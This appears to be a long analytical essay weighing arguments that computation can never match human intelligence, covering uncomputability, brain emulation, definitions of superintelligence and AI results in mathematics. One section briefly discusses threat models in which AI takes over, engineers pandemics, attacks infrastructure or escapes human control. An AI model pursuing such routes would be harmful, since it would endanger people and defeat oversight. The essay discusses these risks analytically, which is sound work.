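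They argue that programs work by deduction from categories that somebody has defined beforehand. A planning program could work out that an engine block cracks coconuts only if its list of the block's properties already included hard, sharp corners, and if it also had the fact that coconuts are breakable and the rule that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them. They compare a program's possibilities to the ways a set of Lego bricks can fit together, which are vast in number but determined by the bricks' shapes. Someone who adds sticky tape and a knife can make things that no list of bricks and connections covers. They conclude that "algorithms cannot jury-rig", and therefore that no computer will achieve full general intelligence.

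Probably nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but a program doesn't need a list of uses to find one. If it can estimate an object's shape, weight and hardness, it can simulate hitting a coconut with the object to test whether that would work, even if no programmer ever thought of coconuts. Roli and colleagues could reply that shape, weight and hardness are still categories from a fixed list. But a program that learns from a camera starts instead with the brightness and colour of each point in an image, and it can form new categories as it learns.

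They might say that even these categories are only combinations of camera signals, and so not truly new. But people's categories also combine signals from their eyes, which reach the brain along a fixed set of nerve fibres. If the brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, a finite table of a person's possible actions would also include every repair that person could improvise. So if combining a fixed set of possibilities doesn't count as real novelty, people don't achieve it either.

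Roli and colleagues also argue that only organisms have goals of their own, because an organism constantly builds and repairs itself and can therefore do well or badly. In their view, nothing matters to an algorithm, so it can't tell which features of the world are relevant. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, likewise contrasts algorithms with living systems, which manufacture themselves and set their own goals. This may be a real difference between organisms and present computers. But to work out that a cork would help, a machine needs only the goal of stopping the leak. A person can give it that goal, and it isn't clear why the machine would have to set it for itself.

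According to Roli and colleagues, an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from "the historicity of internal organization". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, replies that this phrase is an obscure way of saying "memory", and that language models have plenty of it in the numbers they learned during training. Roli and colleagues mean more than memory, since they are describing an organism that has built its own parts. But their claim about inputs and outputs is false of any program with memory, because two copies with different histories can respond differently to the same input.

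### Is learning human behaviour too hard?

Many AI systems learn from records of what people have said and done. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that no one could produce human-like intelligence this way in a reasonable time. They regard the idea that thinking is computation as a useful tool for cognitive science. But they think learning human-like intelligence from data would take so much computation that the project is hopeless, and that any AI systems built in the near future are therefore "at best decoys".

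Their result concerns tractability. A problem is tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. If the time doubles with every extra symbol, an input of even a few hundred symbols can be too long for any computer to handle. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by Iris van Rooij, describes the result as a proof that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a large class of famously difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

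Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* before criticising it. The learning method can draw any number of examples, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. It must find a program, no longer than a given limit, that chooses an acceptable action more often than random guessing would. If two out of ten possible actions are acceptable in each situation, the program must succeed more than 20% of the time. For situations described in n symbols, a margin of 1/n² over guessing is enough, or one in a million when n is 1,000. The method is allowed to fail to find such a program most of the time.

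The proof connects this task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each consisting of a string of 0s and 1s and an answer of 0 or 1. They know that either some short, fast program gets every answer right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and they have to determine which. Computer scientists had already proved that this problem is intractable.

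Suppose a fast learning method existed. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and actions, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If a perfect program existed, the method would sooner or later find one that did better than chance. If none existed, every program it produced would fail the test. So the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since no method can do that, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast learning method exists.

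Guerzhoy objects that the learning method in this proof has to work on any examples that a fast program can generate, including ones that have nothing to do with people, such as the output of functions that cryptographers design to be unpredictable. A method that learned human behaviour might fail on those. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behaviour.

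He tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels of photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. None of the mathematics changes, so the proof would also show that learning to label these photographs is intractable. But neural networks had learned to do this by 2012. One could even use the proof to "prove" that no program can learn to tell light images from dark ones.

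Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and people rarely utter random strings of letters. A learning system can use this structure if its design suits the task. Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, learn from photographs much more easily than systems without this bias.

The fact that people can carry out algorithms, including cryptographic ones, doesn't repair the proof. Guerzhoy considers a person who encrypts messages using a secret string of random digits. Nobody without the digits, human or machine, can learn to predict the encrypted messages, so the example doesn't identify an ability that people have and a learning machine must lack. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, and nobody has defined human behaviour mathematically with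 enough precision to settle the question by proof.

Children also pose a difficulty for a general claim of this kind. They learn to behave like people within a few years, partly by observing other people. If the brain is a computer in the broad sense that van Rooij and colleagues find useful, at least one computational process learns human behaviour in a reasonable time. Children probably depend on a great deal of innate structure, but that structure is itself a suitable learning bias.

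### How close is brain emulation?

If emulation were the only way to build an AGI, its prospects would matter a great deal. An emulation would probably start from a connectome, a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses between them. To make a connectome, researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice.

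In 1986 John White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains at this level of detail. The MICrONS consortium's map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, published in April 2025, contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The consortium had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

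A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres. In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google published images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up well over a million petabytes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) used one of these maps to simulate most of the fruit fly's brain, with the same simple equation for every neuron. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. The model left out the shapes of the neurons and many of the chemicals that affect them. A model can therefore predict some of what a nervous system does without including every detail, though a feeding reflex is much simpler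 than intelligent behavior.

Larger simulations are possible but rely on less exact wiring. In November 2025, researchers from Japan and the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They based the connections on general data about mouse brains rather than a complete map of one mouse's brain. The simulation produces electrical activity, but nobody has shown that it can reproduce a mouse's behavior.

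The worm C. elegans shows how much a connectome, or map of the connections between neurons, leaves out. Its wiring has been public for about 40 years, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the animal does. Electron microscope images show where the synapses are, but they don't directly show how strong each one is, how it changes as the animal learns, or how chemicals drifting between cells alter the activity of whole groups of neurons. Researchers have to measure these things in living tissue, which is much harder to do for every cell at once.

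Estimates of the computing power required depend on how much of this detail matters. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second if a fairly simple model of each neuron is enough, 10²² if the model must include the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and 10²⁵ if it must also include the cell's chemistry. The fastest supercomputers of 2025 performed nearly 2 × 10¹⁸. All three estimates assume that most of the detail in Landgrebe and Smith's 10²⁶ particles makes no difference to what the brain can do, which is plausible given how noisy neurons are.

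In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computation a machine would need to perform tasks as well as a brain, whether or not it worked like one. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, given the right software. That is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation with fairly simple model neurons, and writing the software would not require slicing up a brain.

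## If one human capacity were uncomputable, what could AI still surpass?

Suppose steps 1 to 4 of the chain from physics to AI are true, so that people have some capacity that depends on an uncomputable process and that no program can match. If AI is only computation, it then cannot surpass humans in every respect. But few people who hope for superhuman AI, or worry about it, use that standard.

### Standards for superhuman AI

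In the 2016 wiki entry *Superintelligent*, Eliezer Yudkowsky requires a superintelligence to be either much better than all humans or at least optimal in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games like tic-tac-toe, where a careful human can always force a draw. If people had a capacity that no program could match, every program would meet neither condition in that domain, so no program could be superintelligent in this sense.

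Other definitions allow exceptions. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The words "virtually" and "essentially" allow for a few things that people still do better.

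OpenAI's charter sets a lower standard for AGI, which is to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". AI could meet this standard even if it could never do certain jobs. The Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects, is one attempt to measure the share of work AI can do. According to *AISN 65*, an AI safety newsletter from late 2025, the best AI agent at the time could complete 2.5% of the projects. An uncomputable human capacity would keep that figure below 50% forever only if at least half of the projects required it.

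Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult instead of the best humans. They divide cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and test each with its own list of tasks. They scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. An AI must reach 100% to count as an AGI, so, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, it fails if it lacks even one ability. But the tasks are things like recalling a story or finding a path through a maze, and an uncomputable capacity would matter here only if people needed it for tasks like these.

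Defenders of the argument could object that one missing capacity can impair many others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that people with an extreme deficit in one cognitive domain usually have serious difficulties overall. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that scores 90% but cannot store long-term memories, so it would have to relearn the context of its work in every interaction. Penrose thinks all genuine intelligence requires understanding, of which mathematical insight is one example, so he would expect a machine without understanding to have difficulties everywhere.

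This is a good reply to anyone who treats the missing capacity as a curiosity. But if people used the capacity all the time, AI should be worse at ordinary tasks without it, and researchers can measure how well AI does them.

### What would an uncomputable capacity look like?

If a person could determine whether any given program will ever halt, no program could match her on every question. But for any finite set of questions, some program could, if only by looking up the answers in a stored table.

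For Ada, the matching program can be short. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits. Suppose someone knew how many of them eventually halt. That number takes up at most 1,001 bits, less than a text message can hold. A program containing it could run all of these programs in rotation and count how many had stopped. Once the count reached the number, all the rest must run forever, so the program could tell whether any program of up to 1,000 bits halts as well as Ada can.

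This would not be much help to anyone competing with her, because nobody knows the number and the program would take far longer to run than the universe has existed. Ada could answer in a moment. So although an uncomputable capacity differs in principle from a computable one only over an infinite family of questions, in practice it could give her an enormous advantage in speed.

If people had an ability like Ada's, its effects would be obvious. Ada could settle the Riemann hypothesis as soon as someone wrote a program to search for a counterexample. Mathematicians have worked on it since 1859 without success. Any uncomputable capacity people have must therefore be much weaker than Ada's, or they must be unable to use it when they want to.

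An uncomputable capacity could also be almost useless. A man might answer every ordinary question as some modest program would, but correctly determine whether any given program halts if someone reads him a thousand zeros and then the program's text. His capacity is uncomputable, and every program would answer infinitely many questions differently from him. Yet an AI that ran the modest program would match him in every conversation he was likely to have. We therefore can't infer from a capacity being uncomputable how often a program will fall short of it, or how much that will matter.

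A machine would not have to be perfect to surpass people. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter describes an ideal agent that considers every computable way the world might work, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. This agent is uncomputable, but Hutter also constructs a computable version that, by his measure of intelligence, outperforms every other agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per action. Roughly, it runs all programs within these limits and uses the best output.

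The computable version takes about t × 2ˡ steps per action, so nobody could run it for programs of any interesting length. The theorem also compares programs only with other programs, so it would not cover Ada. But it shows that a computable agent can be better than all its rivals of a given size even though it cannot match the ideal. An AI doesn't have to be an ideal agent to surpass people, since people aren't ideal agents either.

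### Digital computers and other machines

Step 5 applies only to AI that runs on digital computers. If brains use an uncomputable process, then objects made of ordinary matter can use one, and engineers might learn to build other objects that do.

In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, Penrose says that people who knew how to harness the relevant physics could in principle build a genuinely intelligent device that was not human and perhaps not even biological. He adds that nobody knows how to do this yet, and that "it certainly is not going to be via computing". In *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), a review of *Shadows of the Mind*, the computer scientist John McCarthy similarly takes Penrose to argue that nobody can construct artificial minds without new physics. On Penrose's view, then, the limit on AI might last only until physicists discovered that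 physics and engineers learned to use it.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. He thinks the second limit follows from the first because he accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis. But anyone who grants step 2 has rejected that thesis. On that view, a machine could obey every law of physics and still compute such a function.

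Fox's reasoning also applies to brains, because they are physical objects too. If the thesis is true, neither brains nor machines can compute uncomputable functions. If it is false, that is no reason to think only brains can. Humans would have a permanent advantage only if something about the relevant physics worked in living tissue and could never work in anything people made.

The device could be one component of an otherwise conventional computer. In 1939 Turing described machines that carry out ordinary steps but can also consult an "oracle", which answers questions no Turing machine can answer. An AI could likewise use the device only for the questions that needed it. If people were the only source of such answers, the AI could ask a person, much as companies already send difficult cases to human staff. The program would still lack the person's capacity, but together they could do everything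 the person could do alone.

### Penrose's four views of consciousness

The missing "respect" might be conscious experience instead of an ability to do something. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose distinguishes four views about computation and awareness:

- A: All thinking is computation, and carrying out the right computation is enough to produce awareness.
- B: The brain's physical activity produces awareness. A computer could simulate this activity, but the simulation would not be aware.
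- C: The brain's physical activity produces awareness, and no computer could even simulate this activity properly.
- D: Science cannot explain awareness in physical, computational or any other terms.

Penrose holds view C. He agrees that the brain follows precise mathematical laws, but he points out that a mathematical law need not be computable. He thinks a program could not simulate the relevant brain activity, so he expects people and programs to differ in what they can do. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* classifies Lucas and Penrose's argument as an objection about inputs and outputs, which concerns what problems a system can solve, not how it solves them.

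If View B, which the philosopher John Searle defended, is true, an AI could do better than people at every task and still experience nothing. Integrated information theory, one of the best-known theories of consciousness, also allows a conscious system and an unconscious one to do the same things. It assigns each system a number, Φ, for how strongly its parts affect one another as a whole, and a system with a Φ of zero is not conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes three tiny systems that each use three on–off units to count inputs and give a signal after the eighth. They behave identically, but one has a high Φ and another has a Φ of zero.

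Someone who holds view B can say that AI will never surpass humans in every respect, because it will never feel anything. This may matter a great deal, for instance to a patient who wants a nurse to feel sympathy, not just express it. But a lack of feeling doesn't limit what AI can do. An unconscious machine could still design drugs, win elections for its owner or do an accountant's job.

View A doesn't support the argument, because under that view a program could be conscious. View D doesn't support it either. The argument starts from physics, and under view D no physical theory could explain why people are aware or show that a machine is not.

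### Limits that also apply to people

Some limits on computation would remain even if people had an uncomputable capacity. Wolpert proves in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* that a universe cannot contain two computers that both predict the future infallibly.

The proof is a version of the liar paradox. In it, one predictor in Paris and another in Tokyo must each answer a question by one o'clock. Someone asks the Paris predictor whether Tokyo's answer will be "yes", and the Tokyo predictor whether Paris's will be "no". If Paris answers "yes" and is right, then Tokyo answers "yes", which is right only if Paris answers "no". If Paris answers "no" and is right, then Tokyo answers "no", which is right only if Paris doesn't answer "no". So at least one of them must be wrong or fail to answer in time.

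Wolpert's result doesn't depend on how the predictors work. He treats each question and each answer as a way of dividing up the possible histories of the universe, so the result holds for infinitely fast computers, machines more powerful than Turing machines, and systems that include human beings. He mentions Penrose directly, writing that even if quantum gravity does play a part in human intelligence, people are "*guaranteed* to be wrong sometimes". The same reasoning rules out an infallible general-purpose device for observing or controlling the world.

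Wolpert's theorem doesn't show how often people and machines will each be wrong, so it doesn't make them equal. A weather forecaster who is right nine times in ten and one who is right six times in ten are both fallible, but most people would prefer the first.

A more recent theorem seems to favour humans. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the following properties:

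- It is accurate, meaning that it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- Some group of people trust it, meaning that they assume it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level, meaning that it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

In the simplest version of their proof, the AI is a program A that always gives some answer, and its task is to determine whether other programs halt. As in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, suppose P is a program that runs A to check whether P itself halts, then runs forever if A answers "yes" and stops otherwise. If A is accurate, it cannot answer "yes", so P stops. People who trust A can follow this reasoning and conclude that P halts, but A can never correctly give that answer.

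Panigrahy and Sharan avoid Putnam's objection to Lucas by making people's trust in the machine an explicit assumption. This weakens their conclusion, because the human's proof that P halts depends on the assumption that A is accurate.

They also prove a version with a time limit, which doesn't need an infinite family of problems. Let Q be a program that runs A to check whether Q will still be running after a billion steps. If A outputs "yes", Q stops at once; otherwise Q runs forever. If A is limited to far fewer than a billion steps, "yes" would be wrong because Q would stop too early, and "no" would be wrong because Q would run forever. An accurate A therefore has to output "don't know". Someone who trusts A can work out in a few lines that Q will still be running.

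But the theorem doesn't separate humans from AI in general. A second AI that assumed A was accurate could use the same reasoning to answer correctly about P and Q. A person can also take A's place. Suppose a program sends its own text to a mathematician called Anna, runs forever if she replies "it halts", and stops if she replies anything else or doesn't reply within a day. If Anna is never wrong, the program halts, and everyone who trusts her can say so except Anna. Even Ada would have this problem with programs that could consult her.

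Panigrahy and Sharan describe their result as a worst-case limit and accept that a system subject to it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They do not claim that human reasoning is strictly superior. Their definition of human-level reasoning is an "every respect" standard, so a system fails it by leaving a single problem unsolved. The theorem does not apply to a system that is sometimes wrong, as people are. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to systems that give probabilities, but only if each stated probability is within 0.25 of the true one, which few people could manage for every program they might be shown.

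### Would a missing capacity make AI less dangerous?

Lacking a human capacity would stop machines from taking over from us only if a dangerous machine would need that capacity. Many people find it natural to infer that machines can't take over if they can never equal us, and the subtitle of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*, suggests the same inference.

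Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could matter strategically, some of which they say could arrive before AGI. One can engineer a virus capable of causing a pandemic, and another can carry out complicated cyberattacks on power grids or financial systems. Neither has to understand poetry or recognise the truth of Gödel sentences. The *Statement on Superintelligence* mentions dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of freedom to human extinction. None of these requires AI to be better than people at everything, just as human conquerors have not needed to be better at everything than the people they conquered.

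Much narrower systems have already done harm. Fox mentions a trading algorithm that lost Knight Capital Group $460 million in 45 minutes, and a Cruise self-driving car that dragged an injured pedestrian about six metres while trying to pull over. Both systems lacked many human capacities, but this didn't make them safer. A human driver would probably have noticed the pedestrian.

A missing capacity could still rule out some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Recursive AI", which could carry out all AI research without human help and so produce more and more capable systems. If original research required an uncomputable kind of insight, digital computers could never do this, which would close one common route to superintelligence. This is probably the best argument for "AI without fear" that Penrose's position could support. But its supporters would have to show that AI research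 needs such insight rather than a lot of trial and error. Even then, people could supply the insight while AI did everything else, and progress could still be fast.

Economic disruption also depends on the other capacities. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, making human labour economically obsolete. If people kept one capacity that no machine had, its value to workers would depend on how much of it employers wanted to buy, so a capacity like Ada's would make its owner rich, while one like Ben's would not earn anyone a living.

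An uncomputable capacity could make AI safer in one way. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can guarantee control over intelligent machines in general, because a method that worked for every machine would also solve the halting problem. Fox partly disagrees. He finds that the theorem behind the argument doesn't apply to every desirable trait, and he thinks people may be able to prove that particular systems are safe. If Ada existed, she could do better than either of them suggests. Given a program that simulates an AI in a computable model of its surroundings and stops if the AI does something harmful, she could determine whether the program would ever stop. Human engineers have nothing like this ability and regularly miss mistakes in programs only a few lines long.

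## What does AI's record in mathematics show?

Penrose thinks that mathematicians rely on an uncomputable kind of understanding. If they need it for ordinary research, programs should be bad at such research, and until recently they were. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard problems by professional mathematicians, and the best AI system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

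The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. Faulty questions may explain some of the early failures, but not most of the rise. A more serious worry is that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems. Each problem also has a definite answer, such as a number, which a system can sometimes find without being able to prove it.

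Unsolved problems are a harder test because nobody knows the answers. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems, and Epoch has collected 68 that were still open. AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget.

In a much larger attempt, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and on 6 October 2026 published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. Most results took about three hours of computation each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had proofs in a form that a computer can check. Checking the rest will be slow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest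 results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions a senior mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

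On 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of an AI system had worked on the problem together for 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument.

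Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. In October, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

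On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove for 167 years. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admitted that he didn't yet fully understand the result. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper.

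The next day the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a week Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to produce a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed independent checks. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the main idea for human readers, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). Two days later, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". It has not awarded the prize, and it expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous.

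People may also have solved the problem without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

The Lean proof is also relevant to the debate about Lucas's argument, because it shows that Koellner's example, Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom, is consistent. His argument requires that people can recognise that systems are consistent, and in this case they did so with a lot of help from a program.

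### What a proof checker can confirm

Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which compares each step with a fixed list of rules. This kind of mechanical checking defines a formal system, so the result doesn't depend on whether the proof came from a person, a language model or a random search.

A kernel is an independent check on a language model because the two work in completely different ways, and programmers have written several kernels independently. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists four besides Lean's own that accepted the Riemann proof. Two of the four come with a formal proof that they can never accept a false one. That guarantee relies on set theory, which mathematicians already assume, and by Gödel's second theorem some assumption of this kind will always remain.

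A proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement is the one people wanted to prove. In November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its AI system had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. A checker had accepted the proof, but Erdős had left out a condition in two of the three papers where he discussed the problem, and the system had solved the much easier version that resulted, as Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) explains.

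A similar dispute concerns Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object, which is half of another Clay problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the Lean code establishes only a weak kind of existence. The official problem description accepts this kind only if the proof also establishes further properties of the theory, which Woit says OpenAI has not done.

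The Riemann proof is stronger on this point because experts had added the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib and examined it before Alpöge's announcement, and two independent tools confirmed that his code proves exactly that statement.

### Do benchmarks mislead?

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that test scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Models learn from so much of the internet that they may have seen the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. OpenAI had also examined 138 of the test's problems that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Companies can also optimise for the score itself. Some tested many private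 versions of their models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result.

These are good reasons to distrust a table of scores, but not all of them suggest that the scores are too high. Some of the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with private code, on which leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025. They accept that harder tasks explain part of the difference from SWE-bench Verified, where comparable models scored above 70%. The 23% also describes only the models of 2025, and such figures can become obsolete quickly, as the first scores on FrontierMath did.

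None of their objections applies to a correct proof of an open problem. Claude could not have memorised a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there wasn't one. A badly designed test might accept a wrong number, but several independent proof-checking kernels are very unlikely to accept the same invalid proof. Optimising for the score is harmless here, since a sound checker accepts a proof only if it proves the theorem.

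One still has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers that the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website had missed.

Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed tests don't show that machines lack ability. But they also predict that, in tests with fresh material, machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training data, and in mathematics this prediction already looks wrong.

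Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply, based on their distinction between complex systems, such as conversations, and "logic systems", which explicit equations can describe. Mathematics with a proof checker is a logic system whose rules never change, and a program can immediately check whether a step is valid. A nurse calming a frightened patient has no such fixed rules or checker. *Understanding AI* also raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI's record in mathematics is therefore a bigger problem for Penrose, who chose mathematics as his main example, than for Landgrebe and Smith.

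This record is limited evidence even against Penrose. Lucas and Penrose never denied that a program can eventually prove every theorem of a formal system, so no number of machine-checked proofs can show that an idealised mathematician is equivalent to a machine. The 66 Erdős problems that AI failed to solve are not evidence that the two differ, because human mathematicians had not solved them either, and a program might solve more of them with a larger budget.

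The proofs count against the claim that mathematical research normally requires something uncomputable. Penrose could reply that Alpöge chose the approach and that Claude had learned from centuries of human work. But human mathematicians also learn from other people's proofs, and often have a supervisor who suggests an approach.

### Do human proofs fit known formal systems?

People have published finitely many proofs, so some formal system contains them all, whether or not mechanism is true. A more informative question is whether the systems logicians already know are enough for those proofs.

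As far as anyone can tell, the proofs mathematicians write can be expressed in a known formal system. Mathematicians can carry out almost all published mathematics in ZFC, and when a theorem needs a further axiom, they usually state it as an assumption. The company Axiom Math recently announced that its AI agents had translated the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebra and geometry, into Lean. Its roughly 7,654 pages became about 16 million lines of code, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. If the proofs had relied on insights that no known formal system could capture, the translation should have failed at those points.

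Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC. Mario Carneiro showed in 2019 that it is about as strong as ZFC with axioms for "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations of set theory. Some well-known human proofs also seem to go beyond ZFC, such as Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which cites work by Alexander Grothendieck that assumes something equivalent to inaccessible cardinals. But the logician Colin McLarty has shown that a system much weaker than ZFC is enough for Grothendieck's tools, and many logicians expect that Peano arithmetic can prove Fermat's theorem.

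One would expect this if mechanism were true, but it is partly a result of how mathematicians work. They would reject a proof that depended on a principle nobody could state. Once someone states the principle, it can become an axiom of a larger formal system. So if people can go beyond every formal system, the evidence would have to come from how they choose new axioms over time, not from any one proof.

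### Choosing new axioms

Gödel thought that people might surpass machines here. In a note from 1972, he objected that Turing had treated the mind as having a fixed, finite number of states. Gödel thought that the mind constantly develops, and gave the example of set theorists, who find stronger axioms about infinity as they come to understand sets better. He admitted that turning this development into a definite procedure that no machine could match would require a substantially better understanding of the basic concepts of mathematics.

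*What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (Gödel, 1947) describes the two main kinds of reason mathematicians have for adopting an axiom. The axiom may seem to follow from what people mean by "set", or mathematicians may accept it for its consequences, as physicists accept a theory, if it solves old problems and shortens difficult proofs.

The axiom of choice is an example of the second kind. It lets one pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for picking. Many mathematicians objected to it in the early twentieth century, but most now accept it, largely because so much useful mathematics depends on it. A later example is projective determinacy, which states that one player has a winning strategy in each of a large class of infinite games. ZFC can't prove it if ZFC is consistent, but it answers many questions about sets of real numbers that ZFC leaves open. In the 1980s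 Donald Martin and John Steel derived it from axioms about very large infinities, and many set theorists now accept it.

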